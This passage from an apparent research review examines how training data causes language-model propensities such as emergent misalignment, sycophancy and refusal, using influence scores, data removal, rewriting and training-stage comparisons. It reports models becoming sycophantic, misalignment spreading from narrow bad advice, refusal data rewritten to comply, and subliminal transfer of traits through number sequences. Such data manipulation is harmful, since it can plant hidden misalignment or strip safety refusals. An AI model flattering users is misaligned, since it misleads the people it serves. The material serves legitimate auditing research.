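The probe is a direction a classifier learned from synthetic answers with and without the behavior. The other activation method compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on each document with how it shifted them on prompts that bring out the behavior. A filter that only recognized finance would have scored perfectly here, so the success of both methods doesn't rule out the objection. But the activation method removed fewer financial examples than EK-FAC and still lowered the rate of the behavior much more. Unless that difference is noise from the training seed, the method was finding the financial examples that mattered most. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that recognizing harmful content isn't the same as measuring influence.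 On a mixture of good and bad advice, a harmfulness classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly and EK-FAC did so less well, yet filtering with the classifier worked no better than with EK-FAC.

The results are much weaker for broad habits that a model picks up in ordinary fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee tested seven behaviors of OLMo 3, including validating the user's feelings and presenting both sides of an issue. Except for refusal, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that the probe or the activation method ranked highest rarely worked better than removing random ones. Gradients and an AI judge mostly failed too, so the problem wasn't specific to directions. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning data would bring out. This fits the finding that persona vectors form early in pretraining.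 A direction could then represent a habit accurately even though the habit can't be traced to a small part of the fine-tuning data.

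## Does removing high-scoring data change the rate?

Removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowers the rate of a behavior, but often only modestly. In the bad-advice study, removing the highest-scoring 20% of the data lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to about 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%.

### Filtering bad advice

To score the 5,900 examples of bad career advice, Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI sampled ten answers to each of the 44 test prompts from the fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B. They weighted each answer's gradient by its centered judge score, which gives the gradient of a rate that uses graded scores instead of binary labels.

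Next they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
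| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Shorter training doesn't explain these differences. When Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the results hardly changed. Ranking the examples by length or training loss had little or no predictive value.

A more serious concern is that the influence scores were computed from the same 44 prompts used to measure the outcome. Scores computed from only 22 of the prompts worked about as well, but the final test still included those 22. A better check computed the scores from prompts in one category, such as safety, and tested them on prompts in another. The scores still predicted which data caused more misalignment, and they did only slightly better when the categories matched.

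Paulo and colleagues also removed the phrase about harm to humans from the judge's instructions, in response to Gupta and colleagues' objection. The scores didn't change substantially, so the phrase probably matters little here.

The effect went in the same direction on datasets of bad automotive and educational advice. It also did so for every model tested from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, although the gap was often smaller than for OLMo.

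The size of the effect is harder to predict. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate by only 5 points. If the examples' effects added up, the drop would have been larger than the 8 points expected from removing an average fifth. An auditor can therefore use the scores to decide what to remove, but can't add them up to predict the new rate.

Removal had a much larger relative effect in OLMo 2's preference data, where dropping the top 8% of pairs lowered the harmful response rate by 63%. Most pairs in that dataset probably had little to do with harmful requests, whereas every example in the career dataset is bad advice, so the remaining examples can partly replace those the auditor removes.

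### Training on one slice at a time

Removing the least influential examples makes the model worse, which might suggest these examples are harmless or even beneficial. To test this, Paulo and colleagues trained models on only small subsets of the data.

Fine-tuning on 5% of the data (295 examples) gave misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on the examples. Even the least influential examples raised the rate, which was below 5% before fine-tuning. The same kind of example can therefore raise the rate when it is the only training data and lower it when it is mixed with worse advice. In a mixture, mild examples may pull the model toward milder answers. The attribution $A(S)$ measures only the effect within the mixture.

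Training on a random 5% of the dataset produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all of it. Perhaps with longer training the model learns more specifically to give bad career advice, and generalizes less to other topics. The study doesn't test this explanation.

Training on 1% of the data caused little misalignment, but this result reflects the length of training more than the examples. With 59 examples in batches of 16, the model takes only about four steps, all before the learning rate reaches its maximum. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of steps used for the full dataset, the most influential 1% produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate.

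These tests compare the extremes of the ranking, but an auditor may also want to know whether the order in the middle predicts the misalignment rate. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, cut it into ten equal slices and trained a model on each slice separately. The misalignment rate was 20 points higher with the top slice than with a random tenth of the data, and 20 points lower with the bottom slice. The rate generally fell from top to bottom, including through the middle of the ranking, though not at every step.

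Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns to give bad career advice. After training on the least influential fifth, the model's misalignment rate on the narrow task was slightly below 80%, compared with about 95% normally, which means the odds fell by a factor of almost five. Weaker learning of the narrow task could therefore explain much of the drop in broad misalignment. An auditor who wants to know what makes bad advice generalize would need to compare slices that teach the narrow task equally well.

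### Harmful content and harmful effects

*WildGuard* (2024) describes a classifier trained to recognize harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The classifier did poorly on the career data, even though it correctly labels all the bad career advice as unsafe. Because the labels are all the same, they can't rank the examples. Paulo and colleagues instead ranked them by the classifier's log-probabilities, which its developers hadn't calibrated for this purpose, and acknowledge that a better harmfulness score might exist.

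They also tested WildGuard on an easier task, an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one. The fifth of the data that WildGuard ranked as most harmful was all bad advice, while the fifth that EK-FAC ranked as most influential was 96% bad advice. Yet models trained without EK-FAC's selection were slightly less misaligned than models trained without WildGuard's.

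Half of the mixture is bad advice, so removing a fifth of the data leaves at least 60% of the bad advice in place. The result then depends on which bad examples remain, and the AUC doesn't measure that. If the auditor could remove half of the data, WildGuard should do better, because it would find nearly all the bad advice. Influence scores are more useful when the auditor can't remove everything that looks harmful.

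An example's content is enough to judge whether it is bad, but predicting its effect on the model also requires knowing what the model has already learned, what the other examples teach, and which behavior the auditor is measuring. A piece of bad advice could have little effect because a hundred other examples teach the same thing, even though its text is just as harmful as theirs.

#### What the influential examples look like

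One of the most influential examples advises a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Another gives someone moving into sales the fairly sensible advice to practice sales pitches with friends.

Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did, so the ratings don't fully explain why some examples affect the rate more than others.

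The correlation with wrongness seems to conflict with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. But that study compared whole datasets, and its subtly wrong answers could still be seriously wrong, whereas some of the least influential career advice is barely wrong at all. Both how wrong an answer is and how easily a reader notices the error may matter.

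#### Influential examples that lack the property

An example can also have an effect without showing the behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without sentences that contained a grammatical construction or fact. After checking that a model had learned the construction or fact from those sentences, they tested whether influence scores could be used to find the sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but some didn't contain the construction or fact.

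High-scoring sentences that don't visibly show a behavior may still contribute to it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a concurrent study of 15 grammatical phenomena, in which researchers removed influential sentences that a filter for the phenomenon had not matched. This lowered accuracy on the phenomenon more than removing the same number of random sentences did. An auditor who scores an attribution method by how many visibly harmful examples it finds would count this kind of indirect evidence as an error.

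#### Forecasting the effect from the text

A language model could also read the data and try to predict its effects directly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model inspect a dataset and rate how coherently and how broadly it encouraged misbehavior. They combined these ratings in a logistic regression with how often the behavior usually occurs after fine-tuning and how often the target model showed it beforehand. The regression predicted whether fine-tuning would increase a behavior with an AUC of 0.80. Leading language models that were asked the question directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

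The forecasts were less clearly useful for filtering. Chen and colleagues gave them to a classifier that removed examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations, all of which had passed content moderation. On multiple-choice tests, three of the four target models were less misaligned after this filtering than after ordinary classifier filtering, and the two methods tied on the fourth. But comparisons with deleting the same number of examples at random gave mixed results, so which examples were removed may not have mattered much. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered version seemed slightly better than the unfiltered one, but the error bars overlapped.

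### Rewriting instead of removing

The same content can have different effects depending on its format. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text associated with internal features that control emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs derived from them did.

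Luo and colleagues, who studied how often models decline unanswerable questions, also changed what the examples taught instead of removing them. Their query was the average log-probability of short answers that declined 300 questions, such as which sports jersey has the most iconic design. They selected from 64,000 fine-tuning examples the 1,600 that most encouraged declining and the 1,600 that most discouraged it, according to the influence scores.

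Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, which were no more consistent with other weights or with 800 or 3,200 selected examples. Luo and colleagues then kept the questions and replaced the answers with stock phrases for declining to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that the retrained models declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
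|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

When the new answers were instead stock phrases agreeing to comply, the models declined less often. Both effects generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The random control shows that adding declining answers at random isn't enough to get the full effect.

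The rewritten data also made the models decline some answerable questions. With the original data, 77% of the questions OLMo2-7B declined were unanswerable. Rewriting the "discouraging" examples lowered that share to 68%. Overall accuracy at deciding when to decline stayed at 70%.

#### Why rewriting can do more

The influence function gives a simple explanation. If $f$ is the query and example $z$ consists of question $x$ and answer $y$, removing the example changes $f$ by approximately $-I_f(x,y)/N$. Replacing the answer with $\tilde y$ changes it by approximately

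$$\frac{I_f(x,\tilde y)-I_f(x,y)}{N}.$$

Removing an original answer that had little influence on declining can't have much effect, but the new answer that replaces it can still have a large influence. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new answers, the scores rose for every group of examples, and those of the "discouraging" examples went from negative to positive.

Under the formula, an extreme score for the old answer does not necessarily predict a large effect for the new one. Selecting examples by the old answer's score seems to have worked here because the examples at both extremes often concerned unanswerable questions, so rewriting their answers to decline gave the model relevant training. Luo and colleagues compared nine ways of selecting examples to rewrite, including random choice. Selecting by signed or unsigned influence scores gave the largest and most lasting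 effects. None of the nine methods ranked examples directly by the difference in the formula, which an auditor could compute if the replacement answers were already available.

Changing the model's behavior by rewriting the selected examples doesn't show that those examples caused the original behavior. A rewritten example may teach a model to decline even if the original answer never discouraged declining. The deletion results are therefore more relevant to attribution, and they were poor.

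Deletion may have worked better for Paulo and colleagues because they removed 20% of a narrow dataset, whereas the main experiment here removed 2.5% of a broad one. They also used the model's own scored answers as the query, while Luo and colleagues used prewritten answers that the model might rarely give. Finally, Paulo and colleagues averaged over 12 training runs, which makes small effects much easier to detect.

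#### Safety refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B's refusal of harmful requests. The original model had a safety score of 0.84 on HarmBench, a benchmark of such requests. The score fell to 0.42 after they rewrote the examples that most encouraged refusal so that they complied instead, and to 0.63 after they rewrote random examples. Deleting the refusal-encouraging examples, rather than rewriting them, had almost no effect.

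On harmful requests from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples lowered safety about as much as rewriting the influential ones. So the advantage of influence scores depended on how the researchers measured refusal.

Rewriting the examples as refusals made the model safer on several benchmarks, but its score on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to the model refusing harmless requests. But rewriting the examples to comply lowered the score to the same level, so something other than excessive refusal can also lower it.

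### Using another model's scores

Calculating influence scores for a large model takes a lot of compute, so an auditor might prefer to use scores from a smaller one. To test whether this works, Paulo and colleagues compared gradient-similarity scores across models. On the automotive data, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and educational data, some correlations were negative, meaning that examples with high scores in one model tended to have low scores in the other.

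Training noise explains only part of the disagreement. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so two models that agreed perfectly apart from noise of this size would have a correlation of only about 0.8. Correcting for the noise would raise the automotive correlations to roughly 0.4 to 0.75, assuming that scores from all the models are equally noisy, but it can't make a negative correlation positive.

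When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from other models and retrained, most of the scores still separated more harmful data from less harmful data, but the effect was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family weren't consistently better than scores from other families. Transfer between two models could also work better in one direction than in the other.

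#### Why other experiments found more agreement

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that changing the training data usually affects small and large models in similar ways. They trained language models from scratch on ten data distributions and measured their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less training compute. The correlation was weaker for even smaller models on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

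The two studies tested agreement between models on different kinds of comparison. Khaddaj and colleagues compared large collections of text, such as Wikipedia, which differ so much that even a small model can show which is better for a given test. Paulo and colleagues compared individual pieces of bad advice on the same subject, where small differences between models can easily change the ranking.

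Another difference is that Khaddaj and colleagues mainly varied model size, while Paulo and colleagues used models pretrained on different data. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on personas that a model acquires during pretraining, so the pretraining data could affect which bad advice generalizes. This can't be the whole explanation, because transfer was also imperfect between Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Agreement about the loss on a text also doesn't guarantee agreement about how often a judge would flag a model's answers.

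Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution of individual examples, but only for image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from networks a thousand times smaller than the target had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the target's own scores. The small networks' scores were nearly as good as the target's, but neither set predicted the results of retraining very well.

Scores may transfer better when the training data is more varied. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the two OLMo 2 models shared 41.5% of their 1,600 most encouraging examples and 49.5% of their 1,600 most discouraging ones. Two random selections of this size would share about 2.5%. In the three larger models, rewriting the examples that OLMo2-1B ranked highest or lowest generally worked better than rewriting random examples, and sometimes better than using the larger model's own ranking.

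#### Choosing a smaller model

In similar experiments on selecting data to improve abilities, the choice of smaller model mattered. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that smaller models could often select useful fine-tuning data for larger ones, but not all of them did this well. Gradients from Llama 3.2 3B selected better data than those from Llama 2 7B on three of five tasks.

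Data chosen for one model can also be worse than randomly chosen data for another. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), Mistral-7B solved 39.7% of a set of math problems after training on data selected with Qwen3-4B's gradients, compared with 42.7% after training on randomly chosen data. This comparison used one selected dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

One alternative is to build a small model specifically to preserve the large model's influence scores. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model built this way selected better data for Qwen3-4B than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B did. An auditor could try this with the rate of harmful advice as the query, but would still need to retrain the large model to find out whether the rate falls.

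## Can a propensity be traced to a training stage or data source?

Developers train a language model in stages, each using many datasets. A whole stage or dataset usually has a larger effect than a single example, so its effect is easier to tell apart from training noise. There are also far fewer stages and datasets to test. The fine-tuning data of OLMo 3 7B comes from 22 sources, so leaving out each source in turn, with twelve seeds, would take 264 training runs, compared with 70,800 (much shorter) runs for the individual examples of bad career advice. Developers can also act on the result by dropping a dataset, changing its weight or redesigning a stage.

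Most of the evidence so far is less direct than evidence from retraining. Much of it concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

### When sycophancy appears

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic in four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

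*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) argues that later researchers repeated this explanation without checking how sycophantic models were before preference training. The paper checks this in three models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage: OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The main stages are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training with DPO or a similar method. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also have a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is meant for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

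They used three benchmarks:

- **SycEval** asks a math or medical question and then pushes back. The score is how often a correct answer becomes incorrect.
- **Perez**, named after its first author, has users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice. A judge checks whether the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

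| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
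| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was an increase of 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

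After SFT, Tülu 3's sycophancy score on Perez is 92% of the preference-trained model's score. This ratio makes SFT look more important than it is, because the base model already reaches 78%. Of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained after pretraining, SFT added 12.7 and DPO added 7.2.

The ELEPHANT averages also leave out some large changes. On the benchmark's posts from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of evasive answers from 65.8% to 83.9% for OLMo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% for Tülu 3. The averages also exclude how often the model accepted the poster's premise, which fell from 87.7% to 70.5% for OLMo 3. Preference training may therefore change the kind of sycophancy more than the amount.

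Comparisons with base models are less reliable, because these models haven't learned to hold a conversation. On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of their answers were coherent and relevant. Yang and colleagues excluded the rest, but the jump after SFT may still partly reflect the model learning to give advice at all.

The result also depends on which checkpoints one compares. SmolLM3 has an extra stage, mid-training, between pretraining and SFT. Its SycEval score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% in mid-training, then rose to 53.4% in SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would suggest that SFT reduced this kind of sycophancy, but SFT more than doubled the mid-trained checkpoint's score.

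### Checkpoints and counterfactuals

Comparing the checkpoints before and after a training stage shows how a propensity changed during that stage. Attributing the propensity to the stage requires comparing the final model with one trained without that stage. The two comparisons are the same only for the last stage, because a model trained without it is the previous checkpoint.

OLMo 3's last training stage, RLVR, followed SFT and preference training and raised the Perez score from 81.8% to 93.5%. These 11.7 points are more than half of the total increase since pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes both general and reasoning prompts for this stage, so the general ones may be responsible. The increase might also be specific to this run, since there is only one OLMo 3 checkpoint per stage and the reinforcement learning runs of Feng and colleagues varied widely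 between seeds.

The case against preference training is fairly direct, since the SFT checkpoint shows what the preference-trained model would have been like without it. The case that SFT is the cause is weaker, because nobody trained these models without SFT. Suppose the rates were as follows:

| Stages after pretraining | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| SFT only | 80% |
| Preference training only | 78% |
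| Both | 82% |

Across checkpoints, the rate of the behavior would rise by 30 points during SFT and 2 points during preference training. But leaving out SFT would lower the final rate by only 4 points, because preference training would then produce nearly the same behavior. In such a case, comparing checkpoints attributes most of the increase to whichever stage comes first.

### Scoring the datasets

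Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They built a direction from the model's activations on 450 opinion questions, each with an answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't. They then projected a sample of each dataset onto this direction. In this table, zero is the average projection of all the training data they sampled from that model's pipeline.

| Model | Mean projection, SFT data | Mean projection, preferred answers | Preferred minus rejected answers | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
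|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 7 |

SFT data and preferred answers have similar projections for two of the models, but each model sees far more SFT examples. For every model, the four datasets with the highest projections are also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

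However, a model can be exposed to sycophantic text without becoming more sycophantic. Preference training teaches the model to favor one answer over another, so the relevant quantity is the difference between the two answers' projections onto the sycophancy direction. This difference is positive for all three models, so the preference data does favor the sycophancy direction, as Sharma and colleagues would expect. For SFT, Yang and colleagues used the plain projection. The projection difference would be a better measure because it excludes what the model would have written anyway.

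It's also unclear whether the direction represents sycophancy, and it may partly represent a cheerful tone. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consists of math word problems about people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool. For SmolLM3, it consists of summaries, including one of a friendly email in which Michael "is pleased with the progress". Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring datasets often name individuals and use words such as "glad" and "fun".

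Steering gives mixed support. It raised the sycophancy score assigned by a judge, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3 at the layer used to score the datasets. The ranking of Tülu 3's datasets was unstable, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the base and final models' rankings. OLMo 3's ranking was stable, at 0.91, but it comes from the direction that barely affected behavior. Yang and colleagues call the projections suggestive rather than causally definitive.

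The analysis leaves out RLVR because developers release the prompts for this stage but not the answers. It therefore can't explain OLMo 3's largest increase on Perez. Another gap is that much of the SFT data was written by other language models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences could have caused some of the sycophancy that the models trained on it learned.

### Changing the reward

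A better test of a training stage is to repeat it with a different reward and keep everything else the same. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first examined three datasets of human preferences. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether preference data rewards sycophancy seems to depend on who compares the answers and what the researchers ask them to do. The study didn't train models on these datasets, so the margins don't show how much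 sycophancy each dataset would cause.

They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used another model to help write two sets of grading instructions for each, one rewarding the value and the other rewarding its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was positive for all 20 values and grew throughout training.

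This is good evidence that the reward can cause sycophancy, but the 3-point effect is probably not typical. The researchers chose values that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some raised the rate of sycophancy and others lowered it. Compared with neutral grading instructions, the chosen values raised the rate by only 2 points. Putting a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, averaging 7 points across 14 models.

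#### The GPT-4o incident

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

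If that assessment is right, a reward can have a large effect even when its training stage has little net effect. One signal may increase sycophancy while another suppresses it, and comparing checkpoints shows only their combined effect. A developer who saw no change during preference training might wrongly conclude that the preference data was safe to alter. But OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without each change, so the contribution of the user ratings is unknown.

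The incident doesn't contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, because none of their three models was trained by reinforcement learning on user ratings. DPO and similar methods added little sycophancy on average with these datasets, but the effect could be larger in commercial assistants, which may use other data and methods. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that even when preference-based training increases sycophancy, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

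### Regions of a pretraining corpus

Pretraining data is too large to score every document or retrain repeatedly, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, divided OLMo 3's pretraining corpus into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in all, and used a gradient method to estimate each document's influence on four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people's feelings and intentions. The other three test science reasoning, science knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences.

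The researchers considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the signed scores in each bin. If the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the noise 100 times smaller, but averaging doesn't remove errors that the documents in a bin share. Such errors could arise because the researchers computed the benchmark gradients on the fine-tuned model and the document gradients on the base model.

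A bin's average also doesn't show how much the whole bin contributes. With the influence-function approximation, removing a bin $B$ that contains $N_B$ of the corpus's $N$ documents has the attribution

$$A(B)\approx\frac{N_B}{N}\,\bar I_B,$$

where $\bar I_B$ is the average influence of its documents. The largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a bin with a high average may still contribute very little. The average is more useful for deciding what kind of data to add.

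SocialIQA's profile was very different from those of the other three benchmarks. Its correlations with them were between 0.06 and 0.22, while the other three resembled one another much more closely. Literature and social life had positive average influence on SocialIQA but negative influence on the others. The most influential bin for SocialIQA, customer-support text about literature, was 16 standard deviations above the mean and accounts for about 44% of the variance in its profile. Leaving that bin out would raise the three correlations to about 0.35, so SocialIQA would still be the exception, though a less extreme one.

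#### Unlearning as a test

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by making the model unlearn selected documents, which means training it further to get worse at predicting them. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic, using three seeds.

| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning influential documents |
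|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| Science knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 points |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 points |

Only the SocialIQA result is clearly positive. Unlearning the influential documents damaged science reasoning slightly less than unlearning random ones did. Matlin and colleagues therefore describe the unlearning results as evidence about regions in aggregate, not about individual documents.

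The random control is good because it rules out the possibility that unlearning any literature would have had the same effect. But it compares documents within a topic, so it tests the document scores more directly than the map of topics and formats. One could test the map by unlearning random documents from high-scoring and low-scoring bins and comparing the damage. Unlearning also differs from never training on the documents, because it pushes the model away from them and may damage related abilities.

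In two other models with open training data, unlearning influential documents also caused selective damage, but the links between sources and behaviors were different, so an auditor can't assume that a source that matters for one model matters for another. The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it for each model would be expensive.

### From capabilities to propensities

Bins, signed averages and random controls from the same topic would all work for a propensity, but the query would have to change. Matlin and colleagues measured influence on answers to benchmark questions. An auditor studying sycophancy would instead measure influence on the rate of sycophantic answers.

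The result of unlearning would be hard to interpret, because a model can stop showing a behavior when it loses the ability to produce it. If unlearning works of literature made a model worse at recognizing what users believe, it might agree with them less often while being just as inclined to please them. An auditor could check by instructing the model to flatter the user before and after unlearning. If it still flatters well when told to but does so less often unprompted, the propensity has probably changed.

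Topics and formats may also be the wrong categories. If bad advice were spread evenly over every topic, each bin would have about the same average and the map would not reveal it. Categories based on how the data was made may work better, as in the OLMo 2 study, where dropping four source models from the preference data greatly lowered the harmful response rate.

Developers could also build source tracing into training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a method that gives each of five datasets its own tag and trains the model to output the tag of the dataset its behavior came from. This only works if the developer adds the tags in advance. Even a correct tag wouldn't show how much less or more often the behavior would occur without that dataset.

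*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an article by OLMo's developer, Ai2, suggests using maps like the one for SocialIQA to choose which data to enrich, reweight or remove in further experiments. For a propensity, the map could narrow hundreds of possible sources to a few, few enough that the auditor could retrain without each one in turn, using several seeds.

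## What if no single example shows the behavior?

A dataset can give a model a propensity even if no single example in it shows the behavior. Attribution research usually makes an implicit assumption, described in *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024), that the examples responsible for a behavior are few compared with the whole training set. If thousands of examples each contribute a little, or if their effects depend on one another, a ranking of single examples can miss the cause even when every score in it is accurate.

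### Traits hidden in number sequences

The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard experiment:

1. Tell the teacher in a system prompt that it loves wolves.
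2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt about wolves.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

With the best adapter size, this training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass to a student model in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

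The teacher and student usually have to start from the same model. To see why, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small shift $\Delta$. Training on the teacher's outputs then pushes the student's weights by about $F\Delta$ on average, where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's output probabilities on the training texts. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive this for a teacher whose trait comes from a vector added to its activations, and the same reasoning works for weights. Because $F$ has no negative eigenvalues,

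$$\Delta^\top F\Delta\ge 0,$$

so the push never points away from the teacher, whatever the texts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for a single small training step. If the two models start from different weights, $\Delta$ is no longer small and the argument fails. There are exceptions, since some researchers have transmitted traits between different models using prompts on a wide range of subjects.

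A shared starting point doesn't guarantee transfer. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in only 1.0% of answers with a very small adapter and 10.3% with a very large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. The particular numbers the teacher sampled mattered much more than the training seed. An auditor who retrains on one fixed file with many seeds will therefore miss most of the variation in the effects such a teacher's data can have.

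### Which methods can find the signal

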